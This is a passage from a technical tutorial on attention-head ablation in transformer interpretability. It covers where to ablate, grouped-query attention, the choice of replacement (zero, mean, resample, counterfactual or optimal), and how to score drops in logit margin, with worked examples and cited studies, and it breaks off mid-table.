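2. Compute the head's contribution separately, from its attention weights, its value vectors and its block of W_O. With zero as the replacement, the projection's output should change by minus this vector, up to rounding error.
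3. Take the hook off and run the prompt again. The logits should return to their original values.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* includes automatic versions of the first and third checks, which run before the experiment starts. A further test confirms that the wrong hook changes the logits but not the projection's input. The second check is worth adding because it catches a wrong head width, which the first would miss if it used the same wrong width.

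The third check needs the same batch of prompts in the clean and ablated runs. *Periodic Weak Spots* found that the outputs of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, varied with the batch size, so it compared each ablated run with a clean run that had the same batch composition. Otherwise some of the measured drop could have come from the difference in batching.

### Which positions, and how many heads

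The same head runs at every token position, so researchers have to decide where to remove it. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head might combine "Eiffel" with "Tower" at the position of "Tower", and it might also move information about the landmark to the last position, "in", where the model predicts the answer. Removing the head everywhere disrupts both operations, while removing it only at the last position tests only the second.

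In most of its experiments, *Periodic Weak Spots* uses the narrower option. Because information in these models flows only forwards, an edit at the last position can't change anything at earlier positions. In the running example, this edit leaves the vectors at "Tower" intact, so the drop measures only what the head contributed at "in". For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the researchers instead edited the last 16 tokens of a 128,000-token prompt. They note that this has a broader scope, because an edit at one of these tokens can affect the computation at later ones.

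Factual prompts should be run both with the head removed at every position and with it removed only at the last. If the answer margin drops a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second, the head probably affects the answer from earlier positions in the prompt. Readers can't tell this from a table that doesn't state the positions where the head was removed.

Researchers can also remove a layer's whole attention output. This edit is valid after the projection, as long as it covers the complete vector and not just a slice. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a model for tabular data with three heads per layer. They patched single heads before the projection. In a coarser experiment, they patched the complete output vector for one block of the table's columns, which captured all three heads together.

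The drop in answer margin from removing all of a layer's heads at once needn't equal the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. The heads' contributions add up within the layer, but later layers respond nonlinearly to the change.

### Removing part of a head's output

A head's output at "in" is a sum over all the positions it attends to, only some of which belong to the subject. Researchers interested in how information passes from the subject to the answer can remove only the terms from the subject's positions, as Niwa and colleagues did in their study of facts that change with time.

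Suppose a head at "in" gives 0.7 of its attention to "Tower" and 0.3 to the opening "The" (invented numbers), and write v for the value vector at each position. Different edits leave different remainders:

| Edit | What remains of the head's output at "in", before projection |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7·v(Tower) + 0.3·v(The) |
| Zero the head's slice | 0 |
| Subtract the "Tower" term | 0.3·v(The) |
| Block attention to "Tower" before the softmax | 1.0·v(The) |

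Blocking attention to a token before the softmax also increases the weights on the remaining tokens, because the weights must still sum to one. The head then passes on more information from "The" than it did in the intact model. This may do little harm, since Elhage and colleagues observe that heads sometimes attend to a default token when there is no match, and that this token's value vector tends to be small. But if the remaining weight falls on a meaningful token, the edit adds information as well as removing some.

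Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero and leaving all other heads' attention unchanged. If the code does this after the softmax, every term in the head's weighted sum is zero, so the result is the same as zeroing the slice. Setting the raw scores to zero before the softmax would instead make the head give equal weight to every position it can attend to and pass on the average of their values.

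Removing a whole head and removing only part of its attention can also complement each other. *Induction heads* look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablated a small number of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%. It then disabled only specific induction patterns, to test whether the copying itself was responsible for the drop. A study of recall could likewise ablate a whole head, then block only its attention from the last position to the subject.

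### Frozen or recomputed attention patterns

Removing a head changes the residual stream, from which later heads compute their attention weights. For example, an early head might mark "Tower" as the end of a name, and a later head might use that mark to find "Tower" and fetch "Paris". Without the early head, the later one attends to the wrong position and "Paris" loses its lead. Removing the early head therefore causes a large drop in the answer margin, even though that head supplied no information about Paris.

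Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two kinds of ablation that treat this case differently. A full ablation removes all of the head's influence. A pattern-preserving ablation keeps its influence on where later heads attend and removes its influence on what they pass on. The second kind takes two runs:

1. Run the intact model and save every head's attention weights.
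2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and make all later heads use the saved weights.

In the example, full ablation of the early head would cause a large drop in the answer margin, and pattern-preserving ablation would cause little or none. The difference between the two drops roughly measures how much of the head's effect comes from directing later attention.

Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation on small models to study how models use earlier text. A head is a linear function when its attention weights are frozen. Apart from the rescaling by normalisation, removing the head from an attention-only model then subtracts every term that contains it from the logits.

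This neat result fails once the model has MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues warn that removing a head can shift the inputs of MLP neurons enough to "break" them, even if the head had no meaningful role. Factual recall probably depends heavily on MLP layers, so frozen patterns don't give a clean measure of a head's content there. Recomputing everything is the natural default, because it gives the total effect. (To leave only the direct effect, researchers would have to hold the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers fixed.)

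### Shared keys and values

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values carry the content. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, now use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head (*QK-Wanda*, 2026).

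The pre-hook still works because each query head has its own attention weights and therefore its own output vector. *PeekKV* confirms that W_O splits exactly into one block per query head. The code has to compute the head width from 32 heads. If it uses 8, each "head" it removes is a group of four query heads.

Scaling a head's value vectors, as Yu and colleagues did, affects only that head in Pythia and GPT-2, where each head has its own values. In Llama 3.1-8B, four heads share the same values, so this edit would change all four. Editing a shared key would likewise change the attention weights of all four heads.

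Sometimes the aim is to remove a whole group of query heads. *Periodic Weak Spots* tests each key-value head by replacing the outputs of all the query heads that use it, each with its own average over other prompts. In a model with 16 query heads and four key-value heads per layer, this replaces four vectors, or 512 numbers. With a single key-value head, it replaces the layer's entire attention output. The drops aren't directly comparable between groups of different sizes, and they don't show which query head in a group was responsible.

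### Biases and normalisation after the projection

Many models add a fixed vector, the bias, after multiplying by W_O:

layer output = Σₕ zₕ·W_Oʰ + b

The bias isn't part of any head, so the pre-hook is correct to leave it in place. Zeroing the layer's whole output also removes the bias and so isn't quite the same as removing all the heads.

GPT-2 also has a bias on its value vectors. Since a head's attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output at every position and on every prompt. Setting the head's output to zero removes this constant as well as the part that depends on the prompt. This matters when choosing what to replace the output with.

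Removing exactly one head is harder in models such as Gemma 2, which normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation divides the summed output of all the heads by its root mean square, a measure of its size, and applies learned scaling factors, which we can ignore here. Removing one head changes the divisor and so rescales the contributions of all the others.

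In the toy layer, the output (5, 2) has a root mean square of about 3.81, so the logit difference after normalisation is 3/3.81, or 0.79. Removing head 1 leaves (2, −1), whose root mean square is 1.58, and the logit difference rises to 1.90. Head 1 contributed nothing directly to the difference, but removing it made head 2's contribution 2.4 times as large.

The hook stays before the projection, and the second check should compare the projection's output before normalisation. Researchers must then either recompute the normalisation divisor or hold it at its value from the intact run. Recomputing it shows how the model actually responds to losing the head. Holding it fixed gives a drop of zero for head 1 in the toy layer, because this removes the head's contribution without rescaling the other heads' contributions.

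## What to put in place of the removed output

Zeroing a head removes everything it adds, including the part that is the same on every prompt, such as the constant from GPT-2's value bias. Later layers learned to work with that part, so "Paris" may lose its lead when it disappears, even if the head carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the head's output with something other than zeros, and their choice of replacement can change both the size of the drop and the ranking of the heads.

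### Five replacements

Let z(x) be a head's output on prompt x at one token position, before the output projection. There are five common replacements:

| Ablation | Replacement for z(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the model do without anything the head adds? |
| Mean | E[z(X′)], the average over many prompts X′ | How does it do without the part that varies between prompts? |
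| Resample | z(X′), for one random prompt X′ | Does it matter that the output came from this prompt and not another? |
| Counterfactual | z(x*), where x* is the corrupted prompt | Does the answer depend on what the head conveys about the difference between the two prompts? |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest average loss | How well can the model do if the head conveys nothing about the prompt? |

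Counterfactual ablation is the same as activation patching from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. In a variant, researchers insert the head's average output over many corrupted prompts.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Every method in the table is total except counterfactual ablation, which is partial because the corrupted prompt shares its relation and wording with the clean one.

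As an invented example of how the replacement affects the margin, suppose a head adds 3 to logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 on the Colosseum prompt. Its contribution is then a constant 1 plus a part that depends on the landmark, +2 for the Eiffel Tower and −2 for the Colosseum. Suppose also that the head's average contribution over many landmarks is 1, and that replacing its output doesn't change what later layers add to the margin.

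| Replacement | Change on the clean prompt | Change on the corrupted prompt | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in both runs | −3 | +1 | 4 |
| Mean in both runs | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Colosseum output in both runs | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Each prompt gets the other's output | −4 | +4 | 8 |

On the clean prompt alone, the drop is 3, 2 or 4 depending on the method. The margin drop is 4 whenever both runs get the same replacement, because the replacement adds the same amount to both logit differences. Exchanging the two outputs doubles the margin drop, even though the head is no more important. In a real model, the methods also give different margin drops, because later layers are nonlinear and may respond differently on the two prompts.

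The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts go into the average. An average over prompts about the locations of landmarks still contains the information that the answer is a place, so inserting it mainly removes information about the particular landmark. An average over all of CounterFact also removes most of the information about the relation.

Prompts of different lengths cause another problem when researchers compute a separate average for each token position, as they often do. Only the longest prompt has a token at the last position, so the "average" there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also left the padding token at the start of each prompt alone, since its activations are the same on every prompt.

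Resampling works poorly when the prompts differ in structure, because the same position can hold a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Li and Janson saw relatively low resampling losses on a task with a single sentence template and high ones on a task with several. CounterFact has many templates, so resampling only at the last position, where the model always predicts the answer, is probably safer than resampling across the whole prompt.

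### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing a head's output can harm the model's predictions by removing information the output carried about the prompt, which Li and Janson call deletion, or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the model treat the Eiffel Tower prompt as if it were about the Colosseum, or the inserted output may contradict what other components convey, giving later layers a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

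Their simplest example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If we delete that component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we insert the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Both edits remove the same information, but the second also supplies false information.

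Replacing a head's output with its mean can make the head look important even when it conveys nothing useful about the prompt. For example, suppose a head outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later neuron uses only the square of this number. The sign never affects the answer. But the mean is 0, a value the neuron never normally receives, and inserting it changes the neuron's output from 1 to 0. Resampling the head's output or replacing it with a constant +1 would leave the neuron's output at 1.

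To isolate deletion as far as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the vector a that minimises E[L(model with z = a, intact model)]

Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities are from the intact model's. The average is over the task's prompts.

No total ablation can have a lower average loss than replacing the output with a*, the constant vector that minimises that loss. Let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when the replacement is the fixed vector a. Zero ablation and mean ablation each use a fixed vector, so their losses are values of g and can't be lower than its minimum, g(a*). Resampling draws replacements independently of the prompt, so its loss is an average of g over those draws, which can't be lower than g(a*) either. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above g(a*)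 comes entirely from spoofing, since a* also gives the model no information about the prompt.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation. There, each prompt gets its own replacement, which may suit it better than any single constant could.

Mean ablation is optimal when the model's output depends linearly on the component (in a way unrelated to the component's value) and the loss is squared error. Otherwise the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. Li and Janson therefore start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. For a head in GPT-2 small, they fit the 64 numbers that enter the output projection. If they fitted the 768 numbers that come out of it, the constant could write to parts of the residual stream that the head can't reach.

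The method needs many facts with different answers. With only one prompt, the best constant is the head's own output on that prompt, and the loss is zero however important the head is. The constant is also guaranteed to be the best only for the loss used to fit it, so the constant that best preserves the model's predictions may not give the smallest drop in the answer margin.

### How much the choice matters in GPT-2 small

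Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They used the indirect-object task, in which the model must predict the name of the person who received the object in a text about John and Mary. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with other names chosen at random.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
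|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, almost 90% of the typical component's zero-ablation loss comes from spoofing. Zero ablation also produces a noticeably different ranking of components from the other methods, which matters more for localisation than the inflated losses do.

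Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same loss for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must have very large counterfactual losses. These components are probably the ones that carry the names, because inserting another name there makes the model favour the wrong person instead of favouring neither.

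One objection to optimal ablation is that a fitted constant might not only remove information but also bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this, and tested it by keeping a small set of connections between components and replacing everything else with fitted constants. Randomly chosen sets of connections had an average loss of 2.723, against 0.176 for a set selected for the task, so the constants couldn't make arbitrary parts of the model perform the task. This is reassuring about large sets of constants, and a single constant has much less room to add anything.

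The task only requires copying a name from the prompt, so these percentages may not carry over to factual recall.

### Optimal replacement and factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In their factual recall experiments, Li and Janson changed how they corrupted the prompt and didn't ablate heads. They took prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a fitted constant. They then restored the clean outputs of some attention or MLP layers and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise on the subject. They fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and tested both methods on the rest.

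The right answer had an average probability of 30.6% on the clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the loss caused by the constant, and layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% on their own. With noise, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered more with noise, an average of 7.0% compared with 1.7% for the constant. The constant therefore localised recall more sharply, to a few late attention layers at the last position.

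The peak may be higher partly because Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each component they restored, choosing it to bring the answer's probability as close as possible to its original value. This favours a large restored effect, though it doesn't obviously explain why the middle layers scored lower than they did under noise. The score is also a probability, which can exaggerate differences between components. The experiment supports looking for important heads in the late attention layers, but it doesn't show which heads are important.

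### Swapping compared with zeroing

Guo and colleagues turn the disagreement between swapping in another prompt's output and zeroing into a measurement. They intervene at the last token, and their score Y is the logit difference between the right answer and a rival. Each intervention gets an index:

swap index = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2·Var(Y))

zero index = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2·Var(Y))

δ = swap index − zero index

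Var(Y) is the variance of the intact model's score across prompts. They treat a positive δ, which means that wrong content does more damage than no content, as a sign that the component carries content.

The study used 500 pairs of CounterFact prompts. To keep the swapped output close to something the model would normally produce, the donor, the prompt that supplies the replacement, came from the ten prompts most similar to the original in their logit difference and in the size of each layer's direct effect. This matching made little difference. For the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small (layer 0), the swap index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 whether the donor was the nearest prompt or a random one.

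This layer ranked first by their method but ninth by zero ablation, 11th by direct effect and 13th by AtP*, a method that estimates the effects of patching from gradients. Its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index, and δ was 0.103.

The change in rank is due partly to how the effects are scored, not only to swapping. The indices square each change, so increases and decreases both add to the score. The zero-ablation ranking uses the average drop, in which they cancel. If removing a component raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, the average drop is 0 but the average squared change is 4. When Guo and colleagues applied the squared score to mean ablation, the same MLP layer again came first.

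The sign of δ also has a simpler explanation than the comparison of wrong content with none suggests. In their theoretical model, a component's effect on the score has a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt. Let N be the square of the constant part and C the variance of the varying part. Swapping replaces one random value of the varying part with another, so its average squared effect is 2C. Zeroing removes both parts, for an average squared effect of C + N. It follows that

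δ = (C − N) / (2·Var(Y))

In the earlier example of the two landmarks, C is 4 and N is 1, so swapping has an average squared effect of 8 and zeroing has an average squared effect of 5. Here δ is positive only because the varying part is larger than the constant part, since nothing in the example reacts badly to false information.

Mean ablation removes only the varying part, so its average squared effect in this model is C, half that of swapping. As a check, Guo and colleagues subtracted a mean-ablation index from the swap index and again found a positive difference, 0.067. But in this model the difference is positive for any component whose output varies with the prompt, so the check adds little support for their classification.

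### Subject and relation

Choosing donors that share either the subject or the relation helps show which of the two a component responds to. Guo and colleagues took 47 subjects that appear in at least three relations and formed 141 pairs of each kind. The first MLP layer appears to respond mainly to the relation, since its swap index was 0.172 when only the relation differed and 0.081 when only the subject did, compared with 0.214 when both differed.

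Attention at layer 9 showed the opposite pattern. Its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor had the same subject, and hardly changed when the donor had the same relation. Head 8 of layer 9 had the largest index of any head in layers 9 to 11, at 0.041. Layer 9's attention as a whole scored 0.044 on the same kind of donor, so this head could account for most of the layer's effect. It is also the head whose weights partly map countries to their capitals.

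The location of the swap helps explain the MLP result. At the last token, the first MLP layer receives only that token's embedding and whatever the first attention layer has added. Prompts with the same relation often end in the same words, so a donor with that relation will often supply a similar output. A donor with another relation may supply the output for "in" where the prompt ends in "by", which contradicts the embedding already in the residual stream. This looks like spoofing. Consistent with that, donors from the indirect-object task did about as much damage as donors from other facts, with an index of 0.196 compared with 0.181.

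Most of the damage passed through later layers. When Guo and colleagues swapped the MLP's output but held the late attention and MLP layers at their clean outputs, the average squared change fell by 82%. The late MLP layers accounted for much more of that reduction than late attention did.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer had the largest swap index, but its δ was strongly negative. The first MLP layer remained in the top three, with a positive δ and a swap index 5.37 times its zero index. The early layers therefore matter in both models, but the method does not classify Qwen's top-ranked component as carrying content. The classification also depends on the task. In GPT-2 small, δ for the first MLP layer was positive on factual recall but negative on the indirect-object task.

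### Keeping two components

Guo and colleagues then tested whether their ranking identifies components that can produce the answer. They kept the two highest-ranked layers in GPT-2 small and zeroed the other 22 at the last position. The top two in the swap ranking were the first MLP layer and the attention at layer 9. With only these two, the model was right on 70.0% of prompts in a forced choice, compared with 91.2% for the intact model, and kept 78.5% of its average logit difference. The top two in the zero-ablation ranking were the first attention layer and the MLP at layer 8. With only those, the model was right on 57.4% of prompts and kept 26.4% of the difference.

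Random pairs of layers reached 59.5%, so the top two layers by zero ablation were no better than a random pair, another case in which necessity was a poor guide to sufficiency.

The swap ranking's advantage in accuracy didn't last with larger sets. With four layers, the zero ranking was slightly ahead, at 78.0% to 75.4%, and with eight the two were almost level. The swap ranking still kept more of the logit difference with eight layers, 76.4% compared with 63.6%. But it kept only 50.2% with four, so adding layers to the set can make the result worse.

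### Replacement in tests of necessity and sufficiency

The replacement matters more in this masking test than it does for a single head, because the test zeroes nearly everything outside the chosen set. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured the difference in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. For each prediction, drawn from ordinary text rather than a set of facts, Oskin identified a small set of single MLP units and single attention-head channels that supplied most of the predicted token's net logit.

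| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the set: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the set: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement changed the necessity result by 7 points and the sufficiency result by 30. Oskin explains that removing a component with a large contribution to the answer eliminates that contribution, whatever replaces the component's output. The sufficiency test keeps only the chosen set, so it also removes all the components that push against the answer. In this model, their contributions typically add up to about twenty times the net contribution in the answer's favour. Zeroing removes these opposing contributions, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. An average or resampled output preserves some of them.

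Mean and resample ablation may also make a set look worse than it is, since replacing almost every component creates many opportunities for spoofing. Li and Janson found evidence of this on the indirect-object task when they searched for the best sets of 1,000 connections under each replacement. The loss with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled outputs. Oskin's experiment doesn't show how much of the 30-point gap comes from missing opposition and how much from misleading replacements. Either way, the 70.0% accuracy in Guo and colleagues' masking test depends on zeroing and could be much lower with another replacement.

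A small set of components can be enough to reproduce a prediction, whether the other components' outputs are replaced with zeros or with a linear estimate of what each layer normally adds. Oskin searched directly for such sets and found a median size of 16 components with zeros and 18 with the linear estimate.

### Choosing a replacement for a head study

Counterfactual ablation is the most direct way to find heads that carry information about the landmark when each fact has a well-matched corrupted prompt. The replacement then keeps the same relation and sentence structure, so it is less likely to contradict the rest of the prompt. The drop in answer margin can still overstate a head's importance, because the inserted output may actively support the corrupted prompt's answer, "Rome".

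Mean ablation is a good default when no suitable corrupted prompt exists to pair with the clean one, or when researchers want to remove the landmark's information without supporting a particular rival answer. The average should be taken over other facts with the same relation. Researchers can average over a mixture of relations if they also want to remove information about the relation. Resampling from the same set avoids inserting an average that no real prompt produces, but it needs several draws per fact because the result depends on the prompt drawn.

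Optimal ablation is worth the extra fitting when the size of the loss matters, for example in a claim that the model can do almost as well without a head's information. A small loss under optimal ablation on new facts is good evidence for that claim, while a large loss under zero or mean ablation doesn't rule it out.

Zero ablation is easy to run and useful mainly for comparison. If the answer margin on the clean prompt drops a lot when a head's output is replaced with zeros, but hardly at all when it is replaced with its mean, the model probably depends on the head's constant output and not on any information it carries about the Eiffel Tower. Zeros alone are not enough for tests that keep a few heads and remove the rest, which also need a run with means or fitted constants.

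## Absolute and relative drops in the margin

Running the clean and corrupted prompts with and without a head gives four logit differences. Researchers usually combine them into one score for the head, either a drop in logits or a percentage. These two scores can rank heads differently, and there are several ways to calculate the percentage.

### Definitions and a worked example

Let D(x) be the logit difference on prompt x, which in the running example is logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). Let D_h(x) be the same quantity with head h removed. Then:

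M = D(clean) − D(corrupted)

M_h = D_h(clean) − D_h(corrupted)

A = M − M_h

R = A / M

M is the intact model's margin, and M_h is the margin without the head. A is the absolute drop, in logits, and R is the relative drop. Rearranging the terms splits A into two parts:

A = [D(clean) − D_h(clean)] + [D_h(corrupted) − D(corrupted)]

The left-hand bracket is the clean side of the drop, or how far the logit difference falls on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The right-hand bracket is the corrupted side, or how far it rises on the Colosseum prompt. Here is an invented example:

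| | D(clean) | D(corrupted) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Without the head | 2.6 | −2.4 | 5.0 |
| Change | −1.4 | +0.6 | −2.0 |

The absolute drop is 2.0, with 1.4 from the clean side and 0.6 from the corrupted side. The relative drop is 2.0/7.0, or 29%.

A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so a 29% drop in the margin doesn't make "Paris" 29% less likely. In the intact model, the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" are about 1,100 (e⁷) times as high on the Eiffel Tower prompt as on the Colosseum prompt. Without the head, they are still about 150 (e⁵) times as high. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Paris" on the clean prompt would fall from 98% to 93%.

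How much of the drop comes from the clean run and how much from the corrupted run depends on what replaces the head's output. Replacing it with zeros or a mean in both runs usually changes both logit differences. Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the head's own output on the Colosseum prompt, so the corrupted run stays the same and the whole drop comes from the clean run.

### A percentage of what?

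The clean-side fall of 1.4 is 35% of D(clean) and 20% of M, and the relative drop is 29%. All three percentages are correct for the same head, so readers cannot interpret a statement that a head "accounts for 35% of the effect" without knowing the denominator.

Published scores use different denominators. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examine a score that divides by D(clean) alone. Lu and colleagues report that one expert accounts for 51.4% of the improvement from restoring the whole layer's MLP output (0.463 out of 0.901 logits), rather than of the margin. The term "relative logit difference" can also mislead. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), it means the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all the options.

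The denominator can also change how many components seem to matter. Oskin adds up what single MLP units and attention-head channels contribute to the predicted token's logit. One prediction seems to rest on 3,000 to 200,000 components, depending on the model, when contributions are measured against the sum of their absolute values, but it rests on dozens when they are measured against their net sum. In the model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components supply 90% of the net sum.

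The gap between a component's share of the net and its share of the absolute total is so large because most contributions cancel. Suppose the positive contributions add up to 21 logits and the negative ones to −20, for a net of 1. A component that contributes 0.5 logits then supplies 50% of the net but only 1.2% of the absolute total of 41.

A percentage drop also needs a denominator with a zero that means no effect. When M is 0, changing the landmark doesn't affect the model's preference between the two cities, so it makes sense to measure how far a removal moves the model towards that point. But a log-probability of 0 means certainty. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removing one of five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The intact model's average on this task was −0.83, so we could call this a 50% drop. On the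 study's arithmetic task, where the average was −7.44, the same drop would be 6%. In both cases it would cut the answer's probability by about a third. The study avoids this problem by reporting the drop in absolute units.

### A constant preference cancels out

Some heads may raise the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" whatever the prompt, perhaps because Paris appears more often in the training data. Suppose one such head adds 1.5 to the logit difference on every prompt. Zeroing it in the worked example lowers D(clean) from 4.0 to 2.5 and D(corrupted) from −3.0 to −4.5. The margin is 7.0 before and after, so A and R are both zero. A study that used only the clean prompt would report a drop of 1.5, or 38%.

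The margin gives the right result if the aim is to find heads that carry information about the landmark. But the head still affects the model's answer. If D(clean) had been 1.0, removing the head would have put "Rome" ahead.

We can keep track of such heads by also computing the midpoint of the two logit differences:

midpoint = [D(clean) + D(corrupted)] / 2

Removing the head with the constant preference lowers the midpoint from 0.5 to −1.0. Removing the head in the first table lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1, so that head also has a slight general preference for "Paris". Mean ablation would show neither preference if the average came from prompts like these two.

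### Averaging over facts

A study has hundreds of facts, and there are two natural ways to average the relative drop. Take two invented facts:

| Fact | Margin | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 25% |

The average of the two percentages is 52.5%. If we instead add up the drops and divide by the sum of the margins, we get 2.4/8.5, or 28%. This pooled figure is also an average of the percentages, but one that weights each fact by its margin:

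ΣAᵢ / ΣMᵢ = Σ (Mᵢ / ΣM) · Rᵢ

The pooled figure gives 6% of the weight to fact 1 and 94% to fact 2, so it mostly describes the facts with large margins. The simple average weights every fact equally, so a fact that the model barely distinguishes from its corrupted version can dominate the result.

In real data, the score can depend heavily on whether one averages before or after dividing. Miller and colleagues re-examined a set of heads that earlier researchers had proposed as GPT-2 small's mechanism for the task with John and Mary. They ablated everything outside the set and scored it by the share of the intact model's logit difference that remained. The earlier researchers had averaged the logit differences before dividing. When Miller and colleagues divided first and then averaged the percentages, they got substantially higher scores, with a few individual prompts scoring tens of thousands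 of percent.

*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, calculates the percentage of the logit difference recovered on each prompt and adds connections to a set until the average is between 99% and 101%. A few prompts with small denominators could therefore determine how large the final set is. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also averages ratios for single examples, but the risk is lower there because the denominators average 10 to 13 logits.

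A common safeguard is to discard facts with small margins. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) study how models choose each step of a logical deduction. They keep a pair of prompts only if the clean and corrupted logit differences are at least 0.5 apart, because a denominator near zero would give unbounded scores that dominate the average. This threshold prevents the most extreme scores, but a change of 1 logit can still count as 200%. Fact 1 in the table would have passed, since its margin is exactly 0.5.

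*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) uses the same threshold in a study of distraction. If the text "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" comes before a question about the capital of China, a model may shift towards "Tokyo" and away from "Beijing". The clean prompt contains only the question, and the corrupted prompt adds the distracting fact. Zheng and Shi zeroed sets of 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on the corrupted prompt and divided the rise in the logit difference by M. As they point out, an improvement of 0.5 logits scores 1 if the distraction had lowered the logit difference by 0.5, but only 0.25 if it had lowered it by 2.

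Their results across four groups of relations look very much like an effect of the denominator. For heads selected on a mixture of all the relations, they report:

| Relations | Average M | Average recovery | Prompts that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 2.69 | 1.80 | 49% |
| Taxonomy | 3.60 | 1.53 | 83% |
| Association | 3.92 | 1.50 | 92% |
| Part and whole | 4.77 | 1.03 | 82% |

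Recovery falls steadily as the average margin grows. Multiplying the two columns gives between 4.8 and 5.9 logits for every group. This is only a rough estimate of the improvement in logits, because the product of two averages isn't the average of the products. Still, it suggests that the heads may have a similar absolute effect on all four groups, and that most of the difference in recovery comes from M. The filter removed about half of the attribute prompts, so that group's result covers only the cases where the distraction worked.

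The pooled figure is the safer default for a table of heads. The median of the relative drops is also useful because it gives each fact equal weight and isn't sensitive to a few extreme ratios. If the median and the pooled figure differ a lot, the head probably matters more for some facts than for others, or the data contain many small margins.

### Above 100% and below zero

If M is positive, R exceeds 100% exactly when M_h is negative, which means that without the head the model favours "Paris" more on the Colosseum prompt than on the Eiffel Tower prompt. R is negative when M_h is larger than M, so removing the head helps the model tell the landmarks apart.

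A relative drop can exceed 100% because the remaining components favour the wrong answer, or because the replacement itself carries misleading information. Kulumba and colleagues found ablation effects above 100% when the replacement came from a prompt corrupted with noise, and attribute this to degenerate activations. For one control, they plotted logits instead of percentages because the logit differences were nearly the same on all the unpatched prompts, so small fluctuations would have produced very large percentage changes.

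Large ratios are also easy to misdescribe. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a set of components and describes it as a logit difference more than 300% higher than the full model's. A ratio of 3.48 means that the components' logit difference is 348% of the full model's, or 248% higher, when both are measured from a baseline with everything ablated.

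The sign of the denominator can cause worse confusion. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, keep a subset of the connections in a small Llama model and replace what passes through the rest with values from a corrupted question. The score is the probability of the right multiple-choice option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. They measure how much of the gap between the corrupted and original questions the subset recovers:

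| Question | Intact model, original | Intact model, corrupted | Subset, original | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
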